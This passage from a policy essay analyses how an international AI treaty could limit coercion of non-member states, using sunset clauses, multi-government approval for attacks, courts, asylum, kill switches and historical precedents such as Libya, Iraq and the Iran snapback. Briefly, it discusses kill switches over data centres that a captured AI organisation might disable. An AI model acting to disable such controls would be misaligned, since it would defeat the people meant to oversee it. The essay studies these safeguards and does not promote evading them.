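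Finally, the model treats extinction and permanent capture as equally bad. If a lasting capture is only a third as bad as extinction, coercion is slightly better than the alternative even when c is 0.5 percent and nobody undoes a capture. If capture is worse than extinction, because billions of people could suffer under it for thousands of years, the coalition should tolerate much less risk of it. The model also omits the harm from a mistaken limit, which could delay new medicines every year even if no faction ever took control.

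## Limits on what may be enforced and for how long

A treaty could let its members coerce outsiders within limits, rather than coercing every state or leaving a refuge alone. Its drafters could restrict which activities justify coercion, how far an attack may go and how long the power to attack lasts. Earlier regimes have tried versions of these limits, and several failed.

### Coercion only against a named activity

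The narrowest treaty would permit coercion against a single activity that outsiders can observe, such as a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP in a large data centre. To add another activity, members would have to ratify the addition as they ratified the original treaty. This weakens step 2 of the argument, that no jurisdiction lies outside the regime's reach. A non-member could not train large models, but it could shelter a fugitive researcher or publish evidence against the regime's inspectors, and the treaty would give nobody a reason to punish it.

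Such a limit would help the opponents of a captured regime more than people who suspected that the training limit was a mistake. The only activity a non-member could not try would be training beyond the training limit, which might prove those people right.

The MIRI draft is much broader. The September text, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, includes precursor steps towards superintelligence in "dangerous AI activities", whose scope may change through the agency's work. Article XII allows force against projects that aim at superintelligence and violate any of six articles, including the one on research. The agency's officials can redefine restricted research with the approval of a Council majority. The eight governments in that majority could therefore widen the grounds for attacking a non-member without asking any parliament, although the attacker would still need evidence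 that the research was aimed at superintelligence.

Members of the ozone treaty can speed up cuts to a listed chemical by a vote that binds them all, but adding a new chemical requires fresh consent through an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. That is partly why members took seven years to agree on HFCs. The United States ratified the HFC amendment only in 2022.

Without such a rule, the standards being enforced can expand, as they did at FATF, the body behind the money-laundering blacklist. FATF's standards at first covered only drug money. Its members extended them to the proceeds of other serious crimes in 1996, to the financing of terrorism in 2001 and to the financing of weapons proliferation in 2012. Non-members had no vote on these additions but could be listed for failing to follow them.

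A seven-year wait would be harder for an AI regime than for the ozone treaty. If training methods keep improving, dangerous runs will become smaller and harder to detect, and a treaty that named only large data centres would not cover them. One compromise would let the agency restrict a new activity among members immediately but allow coercion of non-members over it only after ratification. Supporters of a ban would reply that the most dangerous project might be in a non-member state, in which case the delay could be fatal.

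### Limited strikes and regime change

Article XII in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets fairly strict limits on force, at least on paper. Protective Actions must be a last resort and "necessary and proportionate", and they may not serve as "a pretext for territorial acquisition, regime change, resource extraction, or broader military objectives". The article also prohibits annexation and permanent occupation. For each action, the attacker must publish a statement of the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping, though it can delay the statement until "security permits".

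If attackers obeyed these rules, a non-member could lose its data centre but keep its government, courts and borders. It could still be a refuge for opponents of a captured regime, so this limit also weakens step 2.

The war in Libya is a discouraging test of such limits. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised member states to take all necessary measures to protect civilians. Its Resolution 1973 ruled out a foreign occupation force and did not authorise anyone to remove the government. A month later, the American, British and French leaders wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue its operations for as long as he was in power. Rebels took Tripoli in August with the help of NATO air strikes and killed Gaddafi in October.

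A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention to protect civilians in Libya had become an "opportunist policy of regime change", according to Forces News' *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign*. General David Richards, a former head of the armed forces, told the committee that "one thing morphed almost ineluctably into the other", as The Nation's *The UK’s Devastating New Report on NATO’s Regime-Change War in Libya* reports. The government defended the campaign, according to IBTimes UK's *UK intervention in Libya 'saved lives and weakened Isis' says government response*, although by then two rival administrations were running the country and the violence had not stopped.

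NATO did not have to break the rule against occupation to bring the government down, because the rebels supplied the ground troops. Article XII has a similar gap. It forbids members to use an AI project as a pretext for regime change, but a coalition might sincerely conclude that a government which keeps rebuilding its data centres will stop only if it is overthrown.

Libya may be an unfairly hard case. Civilians were in danger from their own government, so it was difficult to protect them for long and leave that government in place. An attacker can destroy a data centre in an afternoon without removing the government. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for 22 years after Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. But a short attack can be the first of several, as it was in Iran.

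Exceeding a mandate also makes the next one harder to obtain. Russia and China abstained on Resolution 1973, but in October 2011 they vetoed a resolution on Syria, and the Russian ambassador cited Libya as a reason. Libya had given up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 North Korea's government said the West had tricked Libya into disarming. An AI holdout that expected the coalition to exceed its stated aims would have a reason to hide its chips or seek a nuclear-armed protector.

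### When an attack must stop

Under Article XII, a Protective Action must end "without delay" when any one of three things happens. The agency certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, someone verifies that the target has surrendered its chips or lost them, or the acting state tells the agency that the threat has abated. On a plain reading, the agency could end an attack that the attacker wanted to continue, which is a real restraint. (Another paragraph of the article gives a similar task to a body called AIAI, which the draft never creates.)

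If the acting state never decides that the threat has passed, ending enforcement depends on inspectors, and a government under bombardment may refuse to let them in. Since the June 2025 strikes, UN inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to Iran's enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The strikes damaged the sites but left other governments less certain about the material, and that uncertainty can become a reason for further strikes.

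Verified destruction of the chips may not be enough to end the attacks either. Under the article, the condition for stopping could also include safeguards against restricted research, and a country cannot surrender what its engineers know. A suspicious attacker might therefore keep striking for years without clearly breaking the rule. The rule also covers only Protective Actions, so the chip embargo would continue after the strikes ended.

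A stronger rule would require every attack to end after a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, unless states other than the attacker agreed to extend it. In American law, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 similarly requires a president to end hostilities within about 60 days unless Congress authorises them. The deadline for the Libyan campaign passed in May 2011, but American forces continued to take part. The Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because there were no American ground troops and little risk to American lives. In June the House of Representatives voted against authorising the operation but also refused to restrict its funding.

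The deadline failed because the government it was meant to restrain also decided what counted as hostilities. A treaty could make this harder by listing the acts that must stop, such as missile strikes, sabotage and the seizure of chips. If the rule held, the target would be under attack for two months instead of indefinitely, and could rebuild afterwards.

### Powers that lapse and powers that persist

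A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless states renew it. This weakens step 4, the claim that mistakes and capture become permanent, even if no refuge exists, because the power can end without anyone defeating the regime. If the powerful states disagree about renewal, the power lapses, whereas without the clause it would continue until they all agreed to end it.

The UN sanctions on Iraq had no end date. The Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after it invaded Kuwait. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out the following February, but the Council kept the sanctions and set new conditions for lifting them, above all that Iraq destroy its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Lifting them required a new resolution, which any permanent member could block. International lawyers call this power to keep a measure in force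 the "reverse veto".

In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would not agree to lift the sanctions on Iraq while Saddam Hussein was in power, although the UN Security Council had set no such condition. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the sanctions but could not, because the Council's regular reviews left them in place whenever its members disagreed. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, but the Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after the American-led invasion.

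The Council did set a time limit on the relief. From 1996 it let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, in phases of about 180 days, and each phase needed a new resolution. If the permanent members had deadlocked, ordinary Iraqis would have lost the oil-for-food programme while the sanctions stayed in force.

From 2000 the Council often gave new sanctions a time limit, usually a year. An early example was its arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war. They made peace in December 2000, and the embargo lapsed the following May. The weakness of this approach is that any permanent member can end sanctions by vetoing their renewal. In August 2023 thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to renew sanctions on people obstructing a peace agreement in Mali. Russia, whose mercenaries were working with Mali's military government, vetoed the renewal, and the sanctions ended.

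A single permanent member could therefore prolong the Iraq sanctions or end the Mali sanctions. A simple calculation shows why a majority vote might be better than either rule. Suppose five powers regularly review a coercive measure. If the measure is a mistake, each has a 70 percent chance of recognising this. If it is sound, each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly wanting to end it. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the powers judge independently.

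| Rule | Chance that a review ends a mistaken measure | Chance that a review ends a sound measure |
|---|---|---|
| Continues until all five agree to end it | 17% | 0.001% |
| Lapses unless at least three renew it | 84% | 0.9% |
| Lapses unless all five renew it | 99.8% | 41% |

Real governments trade votes and protect their allies, so they would do worse than this. A faction that controlled three of the five could also renew a measure forever, so a sunset clause protects better against honest mistakes than against capture.

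Majority voting is a particular difficulty in the November version of the MIRI draft because, with only the United States and China on the Council, a majority requires both. If both must agree to end a measure, the same assumptions give a 49 percent chance of ending a mistaken measure and a 1 percent chance of ending a sound one. If either can end a measure by refusing to renew it, the chances rise to 91 and 19 percent.

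### The return of sanctions on Iran

In July 2015 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, endorsing a deal under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The resolution had a sunset clause and an automatic way to restore the old sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). It was to expire ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, which SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, dates to 18 October 2015.

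Under the automatic mechanism, called snapback, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the relief would then lapse unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue it (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to block the return of sanctions, while the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed a resolution continuing the relief.

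Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025 to restore UN sanctions on Iran, citing its growing stock of enriched uranium and its restrictions on inspectors. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed. China and Russia then proposed a six-month extension, until 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), but the Council rejected that too. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time, three weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire.

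*Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) describes the restored measures as resolutions from 2006 to 2010. Those resolutions had no end date, so a ten-year arrangement with three weeks left reverted to one that lasts until all five permanent Security Council members agree to end it. An AI regime could avoid this by giving any restored measure its own expiry date.

Russia denies that the UN sanctions on Iran exist. It argues that the snapback was illegal and that the matter closed when Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Western governments say the sanctions are fully in force. If powerful members of an AI regime disagreed about whether its enforcement powers had lapsed, one might sell chips to a holdout while another bombed it.

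The experts who monitor the sanctions need a new mandate each year, but the sanctions themselves do not. On 17 September 2026, eleven members of the Council voted to extend the mandate, and Russia and China vetoed the extension. The panel had never started work because the Council had not approved any of the Secretary-General's nominees. The Associated Press also reports that a Russian veto ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024. In both cases the sanctions stayed in force after the Council lost its own source of evidence about violations. To learn from its mistakes, a regime should instead keep its inspectors in place and let coercive measures lapse unless they are renewed.

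Deadlock can also spread to unrelated business. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reports that by August the Council had still not agreed on its committee leaders for the year. If such a body had to renew an AI regime's powers, it might let them lapse because of a dispute over something else.

### How members removed a time limit

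States can also remove a sunset clause legally. In the 1960s several countries without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, objected to renouncing them forever. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore had an initial term of 25 years from its entry into force in 1970, after which its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

In May 1995, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a formal vote. Some members, including Indonesia, had preferred fixed periods, because the nuclear powers would then have had to show progress on disarmament before each renewal. In return for a permanent treaty, the nuclear powers supported a ban on nuclear tests and a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. China tested a nuclear weapon four days after the extension. The UN General Assembly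 adopted a test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist.

The decision made sense, because many countries without nuclear weapons wanted their neighbours bound permanently, and a treaty that might end in 2020 could have led some of them to start preparing a weapon. But they gave up the threat of refusing to renew it, one of their few ways to pressure the nuclear powers. Removing the time limit was also easier than amending the rest of the treaty, because extension took only a simple majority of the members and no nuclear power could block it.

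National legislatures have done the same. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times, but they lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to pass another extension.

An AI treaty could cap each renewal of its enforcement powers at five years, and could make removing that cap as hard as amending the treaty's most protected article. A simple majority could not then remove the cap, but members could still make the powers permanent if they all wanted to.

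### Waiting for the date

The usual objection to a fixed end date is that states will wait for it and prepare. The great powers' 1922 Washington naval treaty limited their battleships until at least the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave at the first opportunity. By then its navy had begun designing the *Yamato*, which was far larger than the treaty allowed, and construction started in 1937. Critics of the 2015 Iran deal predicted that Iran would also wait for its limits to expire. That prediction was never tested, because the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran gradually stopped complying.

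The objection is very strong if the ban itself expires. Every member would know the date years ahead and could recruit researchers and design data centres in advance, then begin training the day the ban ended. A government that did not want to race might prepare anyway in case its rivals did.

It is weaker if only the power to coerce outsiders expires. Members would still have to obey the training limit and could still refuse to sell chips. A non-member that waited for the expiry date would gain protection from attack but no new hardware. Still, the holdout with ten thousand H100s would need only about a month to finish its training run, so even a short gap between expiry and renewal could be too long. Members could reduce this risk by voting on renewal a year in advance and by letting the power to use force expire before the embargo does.

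Members might be more willing to let a power lapse if a snapback provision allowed them to restore it within days, on evidence that a dangerous project had begun. Restoration should probably require a majority, because the sunset clause would protect nobody if one frightened government could restore the power alone.

### Dates and conditions

MIRI would tie the end of its ban to conditions instead of a date. Scher and colleagues suggest four: a record of success in alignment, expert agreement on the methods, a globally monitored AI project, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. World leaders might also require progress on unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability.

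The case for ending a ban when conditions are met, rather than on a fixed date, is that nobody knows how long alignment will take. Scher and colleagues think that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with today's race, but might not be enough. If a ban ended on schedule while the problem remained unsolved, the delay might achieve very little. Extending a short ban after companies have begun to prepare for its end is also harder than shortening a long one.

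But somebody has to decide whether the conditions are met, and each added condition gives them another reason to keep the ban. If the Council correctly recognised each fulfilled condition 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would recognise all four 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴) and all seven 21 percent of the time (0.8⁷). Requiring experts to agree is especially awkward, because a government that wanted the ban to continue could usually find an expert who was still worried. Iraq had met a central condition for lifting its sanctions years before anyone could confirm it, and the United States had said that meeting the conditions would not be enough.

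A treaty could use both conditions and expiry dates, each where it fits best. The ban would continue until set conditions were met, while the authority to attack or sanction outsiders would need renewal every few years. Independent scientists could judge whether the conditions had been met. If they reported that all of them had, the ban would end unless a majority voted to keep it, so no single government could prolong it by vetoing its end. But the scientists would be an obvious target for any faction that wanted the ban to last, or to end early.

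The ban might also fail before anyone meets its conditions, if leaders who suspected a covert project abandoned the agreement and raced to beat that project. A regular renewal vote would at least give them a chance to show other members the evidence before acting alone.

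## Limits on who enforces and what non-members keep

A limit on the purpose or length of an attack is weak if the attacker judges whether it has obeyed the limit. Under the MIRI draft, one frightened government can bomb a non-member's data centre without asking anyone first. A treaty could make that decision harder to take alone, and could leave non-members with something the enforcers cannot easily take away.

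### Attacks that need more than one government

The unilateralist's curse applies to attacks as well as to AI projects. If any government may attack, the most alarmed one decides for everyone. Suppose 20 members are watching a data centre that is in fact harmless, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is about to produce a superintelligence. If one member's conclusion is enough, the chance of an attack is 64 percent. If at least three members must reach that conclusion independently, the chance is

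1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ − 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 8 percent.

The rule would hardly hinder enforcement in a real emergency. If each member had a 60 percent chance of recognising a dangerous project, at least three of the 20 would almost certainly recognise it.

Real governments do not judge independently, however. Much of the American case in 2003 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had interviewed. Three governments relying on the same informant would be little safer than one. The November text of the MIRI draft partly addresses this by having the United States and China each run their own verification and forbidding the Technical Body to filter or withhold information from either.

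Both powers must agree before inspectors can visit a suspicious site, but a member can attack it without their agreement. Requiring both to approve attacks would let either power protect a non-member from the other, but it could also protect a dangerous project. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN team that had been identifying who used chemical weapons in Syria, its ally. A great power might similarly block action against a client state's training run.

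Scher and colleagues point out that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" it considers necessary for its security. They hope fast procedures will persuade members to wait for a ruling. A member accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council may ask a non-member for information about a suspected site, but it does not have to do so before a member attacks.

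### Off-switches against a captured regime

A faction that controlled the inspectors, the weapons and the most advanced AI would be very hard to remove. The MIRI draft partly separates these three powers. Its Technical Body has no army, and its ban stops everyone from building more advanced AI. But the United States and China control the Council, supply the inspectors who approve large training runs, and have the world's two largest military budgets.

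The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) is a recent proposal for a monopoly regime whose members could disable its data centres. Under it, an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier chips in a few monitored sites and develop AI there. It would at first resemble the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four neighbours set up in the 1950s to jointly manage their coal and steel, both of which they needed for war. The new organisation's executive could act quickly, but governments could block some decisions and a parliament could dismiss it. The organisation could use its most advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences.

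The organisation would punish violations by restricting a country's access to AI, starting with the best models, then all advanced models and finally computing power. Harsher steps would need more votes. Members would also have their own powers. If perhaps 30 percent agreed, they could switch off data centres remotely, and a large minority could order a pause in AI development against the organisation's wishes. As a last resort, any state with suitable missiles could destroy the data centres, which would be built far from cities to limit casualties.

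Suppose the organisation has 40 members and any 12 can trigger the switch. A faction that wanted to keep a captured data centre running would have to control at least 29 members, leaving fewer than 12 to oppose it. But a faction of 12 could threaten to shut down AI that everyone else's hospitals and banks relied on. Raising the threshold to 20 would make this blackmail harder, but a faction would then need only 21 members to keep a captured data centre running.

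The switches would also have to work against an organisation that owned the world's best AI. It might find a way to disable them or shoot down the missiles. The proposal recommends that Britain and France strengthen their nuclear forces, and estimates that even a leading state would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. On that estimate, members might have several years to remove a faction while their weapons still threatened it.

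MSADS protects members much better than outsiders. It lets capable states act alone so that no group of allies can shield a dangerous project, which also means that no group can shield a harmless one. Supporters would also press reluctant countries to cooperate by warning them in advance what might trigger intervention. The pressure could escalate from trade restrictions and sabotage to missile strikes. The author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm overall.

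### A court for non-members

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council reviews attacks afterwards. If a member complained on a non-member's behalf and the Council condemned the attack, the Council could impose extra monitoring on the attacker, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it. The non-member might still gain nothing, because Article XI does not mention compensation for the country that lost its data centre.

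A court open to non-members would add judges who did not take part in the attack, and a public record of the evidence. The International Court of Justice is the obvious candidate, but it can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it cannot enforce its judgments. In 1986, in a case brought by Nicaragua, it ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels. The United States, which had already stopped taking part in the case, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply and never paid compensation.

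The enforcers' own courts may be more useful. In 2001 the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a terrorism sanctions list, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the freeze because Kadi had no chance to answer the evidence against him. The EU soon reimposed it, but in 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine such cases. The Council took Kadi off the list in 2012. European judges had influence over the Council because European banks follow their rulings.

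A treaty could therefore let non-members challenge embargoes and asset freezes in members' courts. Kadi waited eleven years, so the courts would have to work much faster to help a country whose chips were wearing out. No court could undo a missile strike, but members could pay into a compensation fund in advance, which would make a hasty attack more expensive.

Members can also disable a court they object to. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A review body for AI would need judges who stayed on until their successors took office.

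### Access, money and promises

The MIRI draft leaves non-members with very little AI. Under Article I of the September text, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a non-member could not keep a large data centre for medical research by inviting inspectors in. Scher and colleagues would make a roughly similar arrangement for Taiwan, and drafters could offer it to any state. India, Pakistan and Israel already admit nuclear inspectors to some sites while keeping others closed.

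Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a monopoly regime led by the United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Nobody could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission. This limit is a thousand times MIRI's, so the holdout from the opening example could finish its 10²⁵ FLOP run and publish the results.

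Non-members that respected the threshold and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They could buy access to some of the project's models and trade in products made with AI. Members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries in good standing would also share 10 percent of the project's equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. Countries that lost good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

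If the project paid out $1 trillion a year and about 190 countries qualified, a country of 80 million people would receive some $760 million, or less than $10 a person. A country of 500,000 would receive about $270 million, more than $500 a person. The money would therefore tempt small states most, although a larger one would probably make a better refuge. (If AGI were far more profitable than this, large states would be tempted too.)

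The members would decide by a two-thirds vote who was in good standing. Votes would be determined by equity, of which the United States would hold 52 percent and the other founders 15 percent, so together they could exclude a country without anyone else's support. Aggression against a member is one ground for exclusion, and a captured project might call publishing leaked documents aggression.

In another note from January 2026, on how an AGI project could become a world government, Forethought explains that assurances to outsiders matter because a country that expects to lose its independence might steal the project's models, attack its data centres, or take shortcuts on safety to catch up. Forethought calls for "credible reassurances" but does not describe what would make them credible. When Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia, Britain and the United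 States promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

An assurance is worth more if the country receiving it can respond to a breach. The Forethought plan gives founding members such a safeguard against the United States. Half the data centres would be on American territory, but the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for them. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the full set. Non-members would have neither safeguard, but several of them could be given a kill switch. This would be less risky than giving them part of the weights, because a kill switch can't be used to run the model, though it would expose the project to the kind of blackmail that MSADS risks.

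### Intelsat's missed date

Forethought would also make the project's governance temporary, as the founders of Intelsat did. Intelsat built the first global communications satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, which had most of the technology, signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964. The agreements gave the United States about 60 percent of the votes at first and guaranteed it a majority, though fourteen kinds of important decision also needed some allied votes. In exchange, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent arrangement later.

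The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) committed members to seek new arrangements "with a view to their entry into force by 1st January 1970". But under Article XV, the interim terms stayed in effect until something replaced them. Unlike a sunset clause, this meant that delay helped the United States, which benefited from the old terms. It wanted to prolong them as long as possible, and the permanent agreements took effect only in February 1973, three years late.

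The United States nevertheless gave up its majority. The new agreements capped its share of the votes at 40 percent, moved management from an American company to Intelsat itself and included a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems. All sides had expected the American lead to shrink, so the allies knew their bargaining position would improve. Members could also leave on three months' notice, and countries could decline to join. The Soviet Union launched a rival network in 1971, which remained small.

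An AGI project might develop in the opposite way, with the leading country's advantage growing each year and giving it less reason to share power when the date arrived. Forethought acknowledges this, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage. Its draft treaty promises permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first, but does not specify what happens if members miss the date. Members could also disagree about when AGI had arrived, and the draft would have an expert committee decide if necessary. It would be safer to end the project's powers over non-members on a fixed date unless a new agreement had replaced the old one.

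### Asylum for informants and for critics

Letting non-members shelter people would do fairly little harm to an AI regime, because a fugitive without chips cannot train a large model. Article X of the MIRI draft gives generous protection to a narrow group, whistleblowers and their families. Members must offer them asylum or humanitarian protection, issue safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit. To qualify, a whistleblower must in good faith give the coalition or a member credible information about a violation, or about something else that seriously risks human extinction.

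An engineer who reported a hidden data centre would qualify for protection. An inspector would probably qualify too if they told a member government that the regime's own officials were helping an ally evade verification, but would not be covered if they told only a newspaper or a non-member. A politician who fled after campaigning against the training limit would not be covered either. A researcher wanted for banned work would get protection only by informing on somebody.

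The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite have the same bias, because both admitted people whose knowledge the United States wanted. A 1949 American law let in up to 100 defectors a year, with their families, if admitting them served national security or intelligence. A 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

Critics of the regime would have to rely on ordinary refugee law. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons including political opinion, so the politician might qualify. A government would probably describe the researcher's case as an ordinary prosecution. A treaty could add that no member has to extradite anyone for criticising the regime, and that nobody may sanction a country for sheltering a fugitive who does not resume banned research.

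Fugitives also need a way to reach the country that will take them. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who had leaked US National Security Agency secrets, was stuck at an airport in Moscow. In early July France and, according to Bolivia, several other European countries closed their airspace to the Bolivian president's plane because of a false rumour that Snowden was aboard. Bolivia, Venezuela and Nicaragua then offered him asylum, but he stayed in Russia. Extending the MIRI draft's safe-conduct documents to critics would help only if the countries along the route honoured them.

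### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments deploy AI agents that follow instructions except when doing so would breach a chosen treaty. If a general ordered such an agent to sabotage a data centre, the agent would first check whether the treaty allowed the attack. The article suggests that states could also agree to stop their agents from supporting coups or seriously interfering with any government's sovereignty, which would protect non-members as well as members.

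A faction that relied on AI agents to enforce its rule would then face refusals, unless it could retrain them or replace them with obedient ones. Other states would need a way to check which agents it was using. The safeguard would not stop human soldiers from firing missiles themselves, so it would become stronger as armies automated.

The agents would also need to know what the treaty means. They could apply the Vienna Convention's general rule, which is to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Under the MIRI draft, an agent might hesitate to attack a holdout that was training a model to find new medicines, because attacks must be necessary and proportionate. But the draft also presumes that such an unauthorised run aims at superintelligence, so an agent that followed the treaty perfectly might well help destroy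 the data centre.

The other option is for states to agree on special rules of interpretation and set up a body to settle disputes. Whoever controlled that body could redirect every agent at once by issuing a new ruling. Human forces are less uniform. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and local officials and police commanders decided not to use force against them. If the police had been AI agents, the protesters' safety would have depended on whoever interpreted the agents' rules.

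States could reduce this danger by appointing several panels separately, perhaps letting non-members choose one, and having the agents refuse to attack if any panel objected. But a single mistaken or corrupt panel could then protect a project that was about to produce a superintelligence.

### Rivals inside the regime

All these limits depend on someone who can uphold them when the enforcers object. Nicaragua won its case against the United States but could not collect, whereas Snowden stayed free because Russia, an American rival, was strong enough to ignore US demands. If a regime's members include rival great powers, one of them might protect non-members and dissidents.

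Europe's great powers tried collective enforcement after defeating Napoleon. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to intervene in states where revolutions had changed the government. Britain belonged to their alliance but rejected the claim. It did not stop Austria from crushing a revolution in Naples in 1821, or France from invading Spain in 1823. But the British navy helped discourage attempts to restore Spanish rule in Latin America, and London took in exiles, including Karl Marx and, in 1848, Prince Metternich, the Austrian statesman who had organised much of the repression.

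Rivals can also make deals at other countries' expense. Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted one another and still divided Poland among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795. The United States and China could similarly agree to ignore each other's attacks as long as each kept to its own region. The November text of the MIRI draft does little to discourage this, because neither power can be condemned without its own vote. Rivalry would protect non-members better if both powers had to approve an attack, since a disagreement between them would then prevent it.

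Rivalry would also have to last as long as the regime. Under a monopoly, it would end if one member gained control of the joint project's AI and used it to disarm the others. Under a ban, rivalry might become so intense that the members abandoned the agreement and resumed racing.

Even a lasting rivalry would replace only some of what a refuge provides. China could shelter an American inspector who exposed corruption in the regime, and its army could deter a faction in Washington. But both countries would have to obey the same training limit, so neither could show that a larger model was safe. The regime could exempt a few large training runs to test this, though under the November text either rival could veto the exemption.
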